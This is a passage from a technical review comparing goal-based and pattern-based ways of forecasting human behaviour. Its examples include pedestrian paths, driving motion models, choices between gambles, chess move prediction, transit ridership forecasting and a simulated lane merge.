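The rule also did well when forecasters could submit 20 paths. Schöller and colleagues made the extra paths by rotating the straight line by random angles. This cut the average error from 0.39 to 0.28 meters without adding any information about the walker.

### Destinations matter more further ahead

Tran and colleagues tested longer forecasts on the same recordings, up to 28 time steps (11.2 seconds). Their network guides its forecast by the exits a walker seems likely to use, and they removed parts of it to see what each contributed. The table gives average errors in meters.

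| Version of the network | 12 steps | 16 steps | 20 steps | 24 steps | 28 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Exits included, but no training to pick the right one | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| No goal features | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.08 |

Removing all the goal features added 0.07 meters of error at 12 steps and 0.16 meters at 28. Part of that growth occurs because every error grows with time. In relative terms, the added error was 14 percent at 12 steps, 8 percent at 20, and 17 percent at 28.

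The middle row, where the network was not trained to identify the right exit, is more informative. At 12 steps, the network did just as well without that training, so the goal features must have helped at that range in some other way, perhaps by showing roughly where the walkable edges of the scene were. At 28 steps, dropping the training hurt performance almost as much as dropping the goal features altogether. Working out where a person is going seems to improve forecasts only beyond about eight seconds.

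However, the complete network's error of 0.51 at 12 steps is well above the 0.39 that Schöller and colleagues reported for the straight-line, constant-velocity rule on the same five places. The two groups may have prepared the recordings differently, and Tran and colleagues did not compare their network with the rule at any horizon. The rule would probably do badly at 11 seconds, when more people have had time to turn, but their experiments don't show how badly.

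### Predicting the endpoint first

*It is not the Journey but the Destination* (Mangalam, Girase and colleagues, 2020) introduces PECNet, a network that first predicts where a pedestrian will be at the end of the forecast and then fills in the path. It draws 20 possible endpoints and produces a path to each. On the standard test, its best-of-20 errors were 0.29 meters on average along the path and 0.48 meters at the end, compared with 0.49 and 0.97 for the best earlier network in the paper's comparison.

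The randomly turned straight lines had already reached 0.28 and 0.56, and PECNet beat them only at the final position. This comparison is rough, because scores vary between papers. The network Social GAN, for example, has an average error of 0.58 in Mangalam and colleagues' table and 0.32 in Schöller's, which gives results for an improved version.

Mangalam and colleagues trained versions of PECNet that first predicted the walker's position at some earlier step, instead of the endpoint, and built the rest of the path around that. These versions were less accurate, and accuracy improved most sharply once the chosen position lay beyond the seventh of the 12 steps. The final position was also slightly easier to predict than positions in the middle. If people were just drifting, each position would be harder to predict than the one before, so this is some evidence that they were steering toward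 a place.

Another experiment used drone recordings of a university campus and measured errors in pixels. PECNet's best-of-20 average error was 9.96. A version that received the walker's true endpoint still had an error of 8.24. Knowing exactly where someone will be in 4.8 seconds therefore leaves most of the error in place, because there are many ways to get there. With only one guess allowed, PECNet's error was 17.29, which indicates roughly how much the best-of-20 measure understates the error of a single forecast.

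*Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (Han, Tse and Campbell, 2019) reports a much larger advantage for using destinations. Its method groups past paths into common routes, finds the places where routes split or merge, and counts how often people go from each of these places to each of the others. As a new person walked, the predicted destinations included the correct one 95 percent of the time. Extending the person's recent velocity gave the correct destination 39 percent of the time.

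I would not put much weight on the size of that gap. The data came from 191 paths in front of a single camera, and Han and colleagues tested the method on the same scene they trained it on. The measure also counts a forecast as correct if the right place appears anywhere in its list, so a method that listed every exit would score 100 percent, while constant velocity predicts only one place.

The method is also hard to classify. It predicts destinations, but by counting where earlier walkers went, with no planner and no assumption that anyone wants to reach them. It is therefore better described as a pattern-based predictor that uses places as its categories.

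### Motion as next-token prediction

Driving researchers now have far more data than anyone has for pedestrians on campuses, and some of them have dropped the destination variable. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a report from the self-driving company Waymo, treat movement the way a language model treats text. They divide possible movements into a fixed vocabulary of tokens, each standing for a small displacement. A transformer receives five seconds of history, with the road layout and traffic lights, and predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users, one token each every half second:

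$$P(A_1, \dots, A_T \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \prod_{m=1}^{8} P(a_t^m \mid A_{<t}, S).$$

Here $S$ is the scene, $a_t^m$ is the token for road user $m$ at step $t$, and $A_{<t}$ is the tokens of all eight road users from earlier steps of the forecast. Because each token depends on everyone's earlier ones, the model can forecast that a car will slow down after a cyclist pulls out. The formula has no term for where each road user is going.

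The training data covered 447,000 hours of driving. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, and measured how the log penalty on new recordings changed with the amount of computation $C$ used in training. The best results at each level followed

$$L(C) = a\,C^{b} + L_\infty,$$

with $b$ negative. More computation lowers the penalty by a predictable but shrinking amount, toward a floor $L_\infty$. To use extra computation well, model size has to grow about 1.5 times as fast as the data, in the sense that its exponent is that much larger. Ten times the computation calls for a model about 4.3 times as big and about 2.8 times as many examples. The best models were still around 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation.

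Baniodeh and colleagues think the floor more likely comes from the limits of their data, overlapping training examples, and the short list of features the model receives, which may leave out a driver's turn signal or a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. If the floor instead reflects real unpredictability, given what the model can observe, then no model using the same information could get below it, even by modeling goals.

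A forecaster of this kind can still represent more than one possible outcome. The Waymo team sampled 64 futures for each scene and grouped them into 12, which could separate futures where a car yields from those where it goes first. Unlike PECNet, which picks an endpoint and then draws a path to it, the Waymo model produces the movements, and these determine the endpoints.

The Waymo team also put versions of the models in control of a simulated car. Failures, meaning collisions or progress much faster or slower than a human driver's, became rarer as training computation grew. Earlier researchers had often found that better scores on recordings did not lead to better driving, but they were comparing different designs, while the Waymo team changed only the scale of one. For this test, the team supplied a destination by giving the car a rough route to follow. The model forecasts other road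 users without a destination, because engineers know only where their own car is supposed to go.

Making a model larger helps only while there is enough data. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained similar models on Waymo's much smaller public dataset. Increasing the model's size from 0.8 million parameters to 5.3 million lowered the penalty on new recordings from 1.52 to 1.48. At 11.6 million parameters, that penalty was 1.49, while the penalty on the training data kept falling, which suggests that the largest model was memorizing. When data is limited, a built-in destination might help, as it did for Kitani and colleagues, by supplying structure that the model can't learn from examples.

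### Do the leading models still use endpoints?

Some recent designs model road users' goals and others don't. *Recall to Predict* (2026) draws on work that includes DenseTNT, which forecasts from a dense set of candidate goals, and Motion Transformer, which first identifies a road user's likely intention and then refines the predicted movement. It grounds its own forecasts in a bank of example motions. *MoCAR* (2026) generates a path as a sequence of motion codes, which is closer to Waymo's approach. *PanguMotion* (2026) inserts a frozen piece of a language model into an existing forecaster and reports competitive results on Argoverse 2, a widely used driving benchmark, especially when the forecaster may submit only one path.

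So a good driving forecaster doesn't need a built-in endpoint. Whether the largest ones would improve with one is less clear, because Baniodeh and colleagues did not train a version that had it. A network without an endpoint variable may also have learned to represent destinations internally. Studies that examine the network's activity, such as *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), could test this.

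### A place on the ground

These researchers usually use "goal" to mean a location, such as one of the exits in Tran and colleagues' network. Mangalam and colleagues define it as the walker's position when the forecast ends. If they had forecast three seconds ahead instead of 4.8, every pedestrian in the recordings would have had a different "goal", often a spot in the middle of a square where nobody wanted to be.

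The gain in accuracy from predicting endpoints first isn't evidence that a forecaster has modeled what people want. The same method could well improve forecasts of a rolling ball, because knowing where a ball will stop makes its path easier to predict. Kitani and colleagues came closer to modeling this, since their planner also learned which surfaces people prefer to walk on. But it couldn't distinguish someone who keeps to the sidewalk for safety from someone who does it out of habit.

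A person's reason for going somewhere rarely affects their path over the next few seconds. Two people walking to the same station door, one to catch a train and the other to meet a friend, will take much the same path. But if a sign on the door says that all trains are canceled, the first may turn toward the bus stop while the second goes inside. A forecaster given only the door as each person's goal will make the same prediction for both.

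## Tests on gambles and board games

A forecaster watching a pedestrian has to guess where the person is going and what they have noticed. Experiments on gambles remove most of this uncertainty. The researcher knows every payoff and probability the participant sees, and can reasonably assume that the participant wants more money. Board games are similar, since both players see the whole board and normally want to win. Researchers can therefore fit a model of what people want and a free-form neural network to the same choices, then compare how well each predicts new ones.

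### What a gamble is worth

The simplest theory scores a gamble by its expected value, the sum of its payoffs multiplied by their probabilities. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff $x$ with its subjective worth $u(x)$, which usually grows more slowly as payoffs get larger. Prospect theory also replaces each probability $p$ with a decision weight $w(p)$, and usually counts a loss more heavily than an equal gain:

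$$V_{\text{EU}} = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i), \qquad V_{\text{PT}} = \sum_i w(p_i)\, u(x_i).$$

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, fitted both theories to an experiment in which 179 students in Zurich put a price on each of 50 gambles. The price was the smallest sure payment they would prefer to the gamble. For winnings, the best-fitting expected utility theory had $u(x) = x^{0.98}$, and the best-fitting prospect theory had $u(x) = x^{1.024}$ and

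$$w(p) = \frac{0.5\,p^{0.525}}{0.5\,p^{0.525} + (1-p)^{0.525}}.$$

For a gamble that pays 100 with 5 percent probability and nothing otherwise, expected utility theory predicts a price of 0.05 × 100<sup>0.98</sup> = 4.6, slightly below the expected value of 5. Prospect theory gives the 5 percent chance a weight of 0.0963 and predicts a price of 0.0963 × 100<sup>1.024</sup> = 10.8.

| Chance of winning 100 | Expected value | Expected utility | Prospect theory |
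|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| 50% | 50 | 45.6 | 37.2 |
| 95% | 95 | 86.6 | 78.3 |

According to the fitted prospect theory, the students overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones. Changing the shape of the utility curve can't produce both effects for a single prize. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, $u$ belongs to the reward function, while $w$ fits more naturally in the planner, since few people would say they want a 5 percent chance to count as 10 percent.

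### How much of the behavior a theory captures

On new prices from the same experiment, prospect theory had an average squared error of 67.4. That number is hard to interpret on its own. Different students give different prices for the same gamble, so a forecaster who sees only the gamble can't bring the error down to zero. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measure a theory's completeness, the share of the possible improvement over a naive forecast that the theory achieves:

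$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error}_{\text{naive}} - \text{error}_{\text{theory}}}{\text{error}_{\text{naive}} - \text{error}_{\text{best}}}.$$

To estimate the lowest possible error, they predicted each price from the average of the other prices students had given for that gamble. This lookup table had an error of 65.58, compared with 103.81 for the naive forecast. Prospect theory had an error of 67.38, so its completeness is (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95 percent. Expected utility theory had an error of 99.67, which makes it 11 percent complete.

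The naive forecast was the expected value, which already assumes that people want money and can multiply payoffs by their probabilities. The 11 percent shows only that using a curved utility function adds little to that assumption. It does not mean that wanting money explains little of what the students did.

A completeness of 95 percent also depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who had seen a student's earlier prices could do better than the lookup table. A very flexible theory can also score well because it can fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness together with restrictiveness, which is high when a theory fits most invented datasets poorly.

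Fudenberg and colleagues also predicted people's first moves in unfamiliar two-player games with three actions each. Their theory allowed for players of different sophistication, but for these games it always predicted the action with the best average payoff against an opponent who picks at random. When that action was much better than the next best, the theory was wrong 28 percent of the time and the lookup table 27 percent, for a completeness of 97 percent. In a broader set of games, which excluded only those with an obviously bad action, the theory was wrong 49 percent of the time and the lookup table 41 percent, and completeness fell to 68 percent. Assuming that players want a high payoff gave nearly the best possible forecasts when one action clearly offered the highest one.

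### Nearly ten thousand gambles

Fifty gambles are too few to train a large network. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They then trained a series of neural networks, each with fewer restrictions than the last.

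The most restricted network had to follow expected utility theory but could learn any utility function. The next could also learn any decision weights, as in prospect theory. A third could calculate a gamble's value in any way, but had to evaluate each gamble separately. The last was an ordinary network that took both gambles as input and predicted how often people would choose each one. In the table, accuracy is the share of pairs for which a model correctly predicted which gamble most participants chose.

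| Model | What it learned from the choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The worth of each payoff | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | The worth of each payoff and the weight of each probability | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Which of several utility and weighting functions to apply to each pair | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Any pattern in the pair | 84.81% |

The largest improvement came from dropping the rule that a gamble has the same value whatever the alternative is. Reward functions follow this rule, but the participants' choices suggest that people value a gamble differently depending on what they compare it with.

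Utility functions can still be useful for prediction. Peterson and colleagues built the mixture of theories from two utility functions and two weighting functions, with small networks that take both gambles as input and set how much each function contributes. One of the learned utility functions treats gains and losses alike, while the other gives losses more weight. The mixture closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap between prospect theory and the unconstrained network. Its squared error on new pairs was no higher than the unconstrained network's, and it needed less data.

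The ranking depended heavily on the amount of data. With about as many pairs as earlier studies had used, theories written by researchers generally predicted better than the networks, but the order reversed as the training set grew. The network restricted to expected utility needed about a quarter of the data to beat every published utility function. The newer of the two main versions of prospect theory, which applies its weights to ranked payoffs, did better than the older one on small samples and slightly worse on large ones. Researchers who compared theories only on small datasets could easily have picked the wrong one.

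Part of the unconstrained network's lead also probably came from learning how carelessly people answer online questions, rather than how they gamble. Prospect theory did especially badly on pairs in which every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, the online participants in Peterson and colleagues' study split closer to fifty-fifty than laboratory participants on pairs in which one gamble was clearly better. A model in which some of the online participants guessed accounted for more than half of the discrepancy.

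### Feeding theory into a learning algorithm

BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) was the theory that did best on small datasets. It simulates 4,000 people who each compare two gambles. Each simulated person adds the difference between the gambles' estimated expected values, the difference between their average results in a few imagined draws, and random noise. Some of the simulated people imagine fair draws, while others imagine distorted ones.

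A 10 percent chance of 32 has an expected value of 3.2, slightly more than a certain payment of 3. Someone who chooses between them by imagining five fair draws from the gamble has a 59 percent chance (0.9<sup>5</sup>) of picturing only zeros, and in that case will usually take the sure 3. Under prospect theory with the weights from Zurich, the gamble is worth more, at 4.7 against 3.1 for the sure payment. In both theories the person wants money, but the theories differ on how the person works out which option is better.

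*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) uses BEAST's predictions as an input to gradient boosting, a learning algorithm that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The combined model, BEAST-GB, also receives the gambles' payoffs and probabilities, and quantities that matter in BEAST, such as how likely each gamble is to produce the better result.

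BEAST-GB won an open competition in which 20 submitted models predicted choices in 60 new problems after training on 210 others. The organizers collected the test data only after announcing the competition, so nobody could tune a model to it. All but one of the submissions used some behavioral theory. Plonsky and colleagues later tested BEAST-GB on Peterson and colleagues' gambles and on a collection of 15 other experiments. The completeness figures in the table use random guessing as the baseline, so they aren't comparable with the 95 percent from Zurich.

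| Data | BEAST alone | BEAST-GB |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 88.9% | 92.6% |
| Peterson and colleagues' gambles | 65.8% | 96.2% |
| Fifteen other experiments | 36% | 94.8% |

BEAST-GB trained on 176 problems was slightly more accurate on Peterson and colleagues' gambles than the unconstrained network trained on about 9,000. This is strong evidence that a theory can replace a lot of data.

The evidence that theory is needed is weaker when data is plentiful. With the full training set, the squared error was 0.0113 for the unconstrained network and 0.0084 for BEAST-GB. Removing BEAST's predictions and the psychological quantities raised BEAST-GB's error only to 0.0092, so about three quarters of its lead over the network remained. That remaining lead may have come from the learning algorithm, or from simple inputs that were kept, such as the difference in expected value. *Using Machine Learning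 to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* reports that a version of BEAST with parameters learned from the data predicts about as well as deep networks on the largest public dataset.

BEAST did badly on the fifteen other experiments because it weights expected value heavily, while participants in many of those experiments mostly ignored expected value. It still ranked the problems in roughly the right order, so the learning algorithm could correct the bias and use the ranking. A version of prospect theory reached 93.8 percent on the same data without any machine learning, only a point below BEAST-GB. The best pure theory on one collection of gambles can therefore do poorly on another.

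Researchers can also build a theory into a network through training. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) first trained networks to imitate choices generated by a theory, then trained them further on a small amount of human data. The resulting networks beat all previous results on two benchmark datasets. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, 2026) used the same approach in four studies of how people learn concepts, and it outperformed the traditional approaches.

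However, the theory has to fit how the gambles are presented. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tested gambles described in words instead of numbers. Models trained without behavioral theory predicted people's choices better than models built around BEAST, which was designed for numerical payoffs and probabilities.

### Chess prediction without search

A conventional chess program is a planner with a fixed goal. It searches possible continuations and picks the move most likely to lead to a win. To make such a program play like a weaker person, developers usually limit how far ahead it can search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) tested whether this limit also makes the program better at predicting weaker players' moves.

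Researchers limited the chess program Stockfish to 15 different search depths and compared its moves with those of people on the website Lichess. The strongest version predicted moves best for players at almost every level, even though it plays far better than any of them. Every version also matched strong players more often than weak ones. Weak players apparently don't make the same mistakes as a good program that looks only a few moves ahead.

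The researchers then trained a network called Maia on human games. Maia receives the current position and the recent moves, and gives a probability for each legal move without searching ahead. It predicted human moves much better than Stockfish or Leela, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers trained nine versions, each on games by players in a narrow rating range, and each was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on.

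Maia's success fits an old account of chess skill. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* explains that players look ahead but also memorize common arrangements of pieces and the moves that usually go with them. A network can learn those associations directly from games. Maia may also have learned some look-ahead internally, but this cannot be determined from its accuracy alone.

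*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with a single network for all skill levels, and *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, with a new architecture. More recent models have improved mainly by using information beyond the position. *Otter* (2026) describes a network that also receives the history of the game and the time on the clock. It predicted 55.2 percent of moves correctly, compared with a published 53.3 percent for Maia-2. A version of Otter that received only the position predicted 47.6 percent, so most of Otter's advantage over Maia-2 can't be due to a better network design.

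Clock information helps predict human chess moves most when players have little time left. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), a network given this information beat Maia-3 by 1.3 percentage points overall and by 4.9 points in severe time trouble. Shuffling the clock readings removed 4.3 of those 4.9 points. Maia-3 was at a disadvantage because it had not trained on positions with little time left, but the shuffling test shows that the new network used the clock.

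No one knows how close these models are to the best possible accuracy. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that the best possible accuracy for amateurs is far below 100 percent, because even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position. A lookup table like the one for the Zurich gambles can't measure this limit, since few positions outside the opening occur often enough.

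Knowing who is playing can improve predictions, but usually only with a lot of data. *Matilda* (2026) cites earlier work in which adjusting Maia to one player raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points when at least 5,000 of that player's games were available. With about 1,000 games, the adjusted network often did worse than the original. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), a similar adjustment to Maia-2 added only half a percent. *Matilda* reports that about 20 games from a new player can be enough when the model starts from the profiles of similar players with many recorded games.

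### Combining imitation with search

If stronger players choose better moves, a forecaster should be able to improve on imitation by checking which human-looking moves work. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed search methods of this kind for several games, including chess and Go, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*.

A simple version of the idea starts with an imitation network's probabilities $\tau(a)$ and the values $Q(a)$ that a search assigns to the moves. It then chooses the policy

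$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi'} \left[\sum_a \pi'(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \tau)\right],$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy departs from the imitation network. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from it. The solution is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,\exp(Q(a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} \tau(a')\,\exp(Q(a')/\lambda)}.$$

If the imitation network gives every move the same probability, the combined rule becomes the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The Boltzmann rule alone treats two equally bad moves as equally likely, while the combined rule can assign a higher probability to a trap people often fall into than to an equally bad move nobody would consider.

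Suppose an imitation network gives a tempting capture a probability of 0.7 and a quiet move 0.3. The search estimates that the capture wins 40 percent of the time and the quiet move 60 percent. The quiet move's probability then rises to 0.39 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and to 0.76 with $\lambda = 0.1$. A low $\lambda$ would suit a grandmaster, who is likely to see the problem with the capture, and a high one would suit a beginner.

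Search should therefore improve forecasts most when the players are strong, especially if a network has too few of their games to learn their moves directly. For weaker players, a search that looks too far ahead would make the forecast worse at predicting their mistakes. Stockfish matched strong players' moves more closely than weaker players' moves, which supports this reasoning, though it did not combine its search with a model of human moves.

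### Four-in-a-row and the missing ceiling

Four-in-a-row is simple enough for researchers to write down a detailed theory of how people plan. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports about 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> unfinished positions, far too many for a person to consider or a lookup table to cover.

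*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* describes a planning model that an earlier study fitted to people with hours of practice. The model estimates the value of a position and repeatedly explores the continuations that look most promising. On average, the fitted model expanded its search 636 times before choosing a move, which corresponds to looking about five moves ahead.

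People who have just learned a game seem to plan differently from experts. The same paper argues that they value positions in a simpler way and search much less deeply than this expert model does. A forecaster who knew that a player wanted to win and was planning would still need to know how much practice the player had had.

The best accuracy such a planning model could achieve is hard to estimate without a lookup table. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trained deep networks on a very large set of human moves and used their accuracy as an estimate of this ceiling. To improve the theory of planning, researchers can examine the positions where a network predicts better than the planning model and look for something the theory has missed.

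This estimate of the best achievable performance can be too low, because a better network might find patterns that the first one missed. For example, BEAST-GB predicted people's choices between Peterson and colleagues' gambles considerably better than the unconstrained network they had used for the estimate. Fudenberg and colleagues raise the same concern about using learning algorithms as benchmarks.

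### When the goal is already known

Maia-2 was trained on 9.1 billion chess positions, while the largest gamble dataset has fewer than 10,000 problems. This difference probably explains much of why networks without an explicit theory do so well in chess, but the best results on gambles come from combining theory and learning. Neither domain tests whether a forecaster can work out what someone wants. Almost everyone in a rated chess game is trying to win, so predicting their moves mostly means learning what mistakes they make, including what they overlook at each skill level.

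Even in chess, players' aims can change during a game. McIlroy-Young and colleagues left the fastest games out of their data because players in them often care more about not running out of time than about finding good moves. A player with five seconds left may make any safe move and hope that the opponent's clock runs out first. Giving a network the remaining time helps it predict such moves, but the improvement could reflect either a change in the player's immediate aim or a lack of time to think.

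A father who is secretly letting his daughter win at chess is harder to predict. A network trained on rated games will predict that he takes her undefended queen, because players of his strength nearly always do. An inverse planner whose only candidate goal is winning will make the same wrong prediction and treat each missed capture as an error. If its candidate goals also include losing without making it obvious, a few missed captures may be enough for it to predict that he will leave the next piece alone too.

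## Prediction when conditions change

A shop sells coffee at half price one week in every four. A hundred households each drink a packet a week and buy four packets during each sale. The shop's records show 400 packets sold in each half-price week and none in the other three. The owner then makes the half price permanent. A forecaster who extends the pattern in the records will predict sales of 400 packets a week. One who knows that each household wants a packet a week, as cheaply as possible, will predict 100, because nobody needs to stock up anymore.

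This is the strongest argument for modeling goals. When circumstances change, people often want the same things as before but have to do something different to get them. If $E$ stands for the conditions a person faces, Armstrong and Mindermann's formula becomes

$$\pi_E = p(R, E).$$

The policy $\pi_E$ can be learned from records of behavior under $E$. When the conditions change to $E'$, someone who knows the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$ can work out the new policy, $p(R, E')$, but the old records may contain very little information about it.

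The economist Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that forecasters need to know the causes of people's behavior only when they are predicting what will happen if those causes change. If the shop keeps its old schedule of sales, its records are enough for a forecast. Robert Lucas made the argument famous in 1976 by applying it to the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Those models projected past relationships into the future, but the relationships depended partly on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy could change them. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Similarly, the shop's figure of 400 depended on customers expecting the price to go back up.

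The goal-based forecast can fail too. Some households may drink more coffee once it is always cheap, which would mean their wants have changed. Others may keep filling the cupboard out of habit, much as the extensively trained rats kept pressing the lever.

### Forecasting a railway before it opened

In the early 1970s, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was still under construction around San Francisco, so there were no records of anyone choosing to ride it. The economist Daniel McFadden saw this as a severe test for a new way of forecasting travel, and described the result in Access Magazine.

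Planners at the time mostly used gravity models, which divide a city into zones and make the number of trips between two zones proportional to their sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. These models are useful for projecting existing flows, but McFadden thought they were poor at predicting the effect of rerouting a bus line or opening a railway.

McFadden modeled the choices of individual travelers instead. In his model, each way of traveling has a value that depends on features such as cost and waiting time, and tastes vary from person to person. The simplest version, the multinomial logit model, turns these values into probabilities with the same formula as the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$. The forecaster estimates from existing trips how much weight people give each feature, then applies the same weights to a new option.

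For example, suppose data on existing trips show that each minute of travel lowers an option's value by 0.04 and each dollar lowers it by 0.2. Driving takes 30 minutes and costs $5, so its value is −2.2. The bus takes 50 minutes and costs $2, so its value is −2.4, and the model predicts that people will drive on 55 percent of trips. A new train that takes 35 minutes and costs $3 would have a value of −2.0. Before anyone has ridden it, the model can predict that people will take it on 40 percent of trips.

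McFadden's team surveyed travelers in 1972 and 1973, made a forecast, and interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975, when BART was running.

| | BART's share of work trips |
|---|---|
| Official forecast, 1973 | About 15% |
| McFadden's forecast | 6.3% |
| Actual share, 1975 | 6.2% |

McFadden admits that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus once BART was running. The logit formula may have contributed to the error about buses. In the example above, the train takes riders from cars and buses in proportion to their existing shares, but a real train might draw mostly bus passengers.

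Beating the official forecast is also weaker evidence than it seems, because that forecast relied only loosely on gravity-model calculations and McFadden says that enthusiasm for the project inflated it. Official forecasts for American rail projects were often far too high. Transfers Magazine (2019) describes a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of ten federally funded projects, in which forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65 percent. BART does show that a model of what travelers want can give a sensible forecast for a new travel option. But one accurate forecast, in which some errors may have canceled out, can't show how reliable such forecasts are.

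### A simulated merge

Swamy and colleagues compared goal-based and pattern-based prediction in a setting where they could control how people behaved. In their redesigned driving simulation, a robot car drives in the middle of three lanes with a human driver behind it. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. The robot can wait for the human to pass in the left lane, or merge into that lane first and rely on the human to slow down. Merging first earns more reward, but the robot will try it only if it predicts that the human will make room.

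The "human" was a program that planned five steps ahead, weighing progress against hitting other cars, straying from its lane, leaving the road and steering or accelerating too sharply. The goal-based learner used the same factors and planning method, so it only had to estimate the weights, which it did by inverse reinforcement learning. The pattern-based learner was a neural network that predicted the human's next moves from the two cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. Both learners started with recordings of the human driving alone.

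| Learner | Further data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based | A robot driving past at constant speed | Merged in front from the start, then improved |
| Neural network | A robot driving past at constant speed | Never learned to merge in front |
| Neural network | The robot's own attempts | Never learned to merge in front |
| Neural network | Its own attempts, plus examples of ideal robot driving | Eventually did about as well as the goal-based learner, with about ten times the data |

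The goal-based learner could merge in front of the human before it had any data on how the human reacts to other cars. It was built on the assumption that people avoid collisions, which implies that they will slow down for a car that pulls in ahead. The network was trained only on a human driving alone, so its forecasts barely changed with the robot's plan. The robot therefore stayed behind and never collected the data that would have corrected the forecasts. The network learned only when Swamy and colleagues gave it examples of ideal driving, which required already knowing how the human would respond. A robot that learned by trial and error, without predicting the human, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse.

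This test was as favorable to the goal-based learner as possible, because the learner's theory of the driver was exactly right. Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in ways the theory didn't cover. Some of the new drivers had blind spots, planned only one step ahead, or braked in panic when another car came close. When trained on each new driver, the goal-based learner still did better at first. The network caught up in most cases but didn't overtake it.

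Part of the reason was luck. An aggressive driver tried to stay in front of the robot, and the goal-based learner wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down. The robot's planner looked only a short way ahead and undervalued merging early. The false forecast made the planner favor merging, which was the better choice over the whole drive. In another task, the same forecasting error might have caused a crash. Swamy and colleagues expect that a network with enough of the right data would usually overtake a goal-based learner whose assumptions are wrong.

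They also trained both learners on the original driver and tested them on the changed ones without retraining. The goal-based learner generally did better. Several of the changed drivers were slower than the original, which made merging easier, but the network's forecasts got worse because the situations no longer resembled its training data. With drivers who disliked having a car in their blind spot, or who swerved at the slightest sign of a merge, both learners did about as well as before.

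Swamy and colleagues measured the robot's reward, which is an unreliable guide to how well the robot predicted the human. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, found a similar mismatch when they used models of people as practice partners for robots. They built eight models of motorway drivers and six of people handing over an object, and scored each on how closely its movements resembled recorded human movements. They then trained a robot with each model and tested each robot with separately built models of every type.

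No measure of resemblance reliably identified the best practice partner in both tasks. One measure, the average difference in features such as speed and acceleration, picked the best partner or one practically as good for driving, but the worst for handovers. The driving model it picked was a neural network whose simulated cars had a crash rate of 63 percent. Jiang and colleagues think that difficult partners may teach a robot to cope with more situations, although partners that moved at random taught it little. Training with the same type of model used in the test wasn't always best either. When the test used a standard car-following model, the robot trained with that model scored lower than robots trained with any of five other driver models.

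A robot can therefore benefit from an inaccurate model of human behavior, so the merging experiment is only indirect evidence about forecasting.

### Taking a theory of gambles to new people

Economists have more direct evidence, which comes from real people and measures prediction error. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) uses the prices that people in 44 groups put on gambles, collected from 14 published papers. It compares expected utility theory and prospect theory with two flexible methods that assume nothing about how people value money. These are a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression, which predicts the price of a gamble from the prices of similar ones.

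When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested each method on the same group, both flexible methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but prospect theory's error averaged only 1.06 times the random forest's. They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. They divided its error by the lowest error any of their methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group, so a score of 1 means the method matched that lowest error. With the best and worst 5 percent of cases excluded, prospect theory scored between 1.02 and 2.62, and the random forest between 1.02 and 6.42. The random forest often transferred well, but its failures were much worse than prospect theory's. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap between the two methods.

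The flexible methods may have learned quirks of one group that another group didn't share, but that can't be the only reason they fell behind the theories. In one of the papers, researchers had offered almost exactly the same 27 gambles in 30 countries. When Andrews and colleagues used only those groups, so that the people changed but the gambles barely did, the theories and the flexible methods had nearly the same errors. The flexible methods fell behind when the gambles changed.

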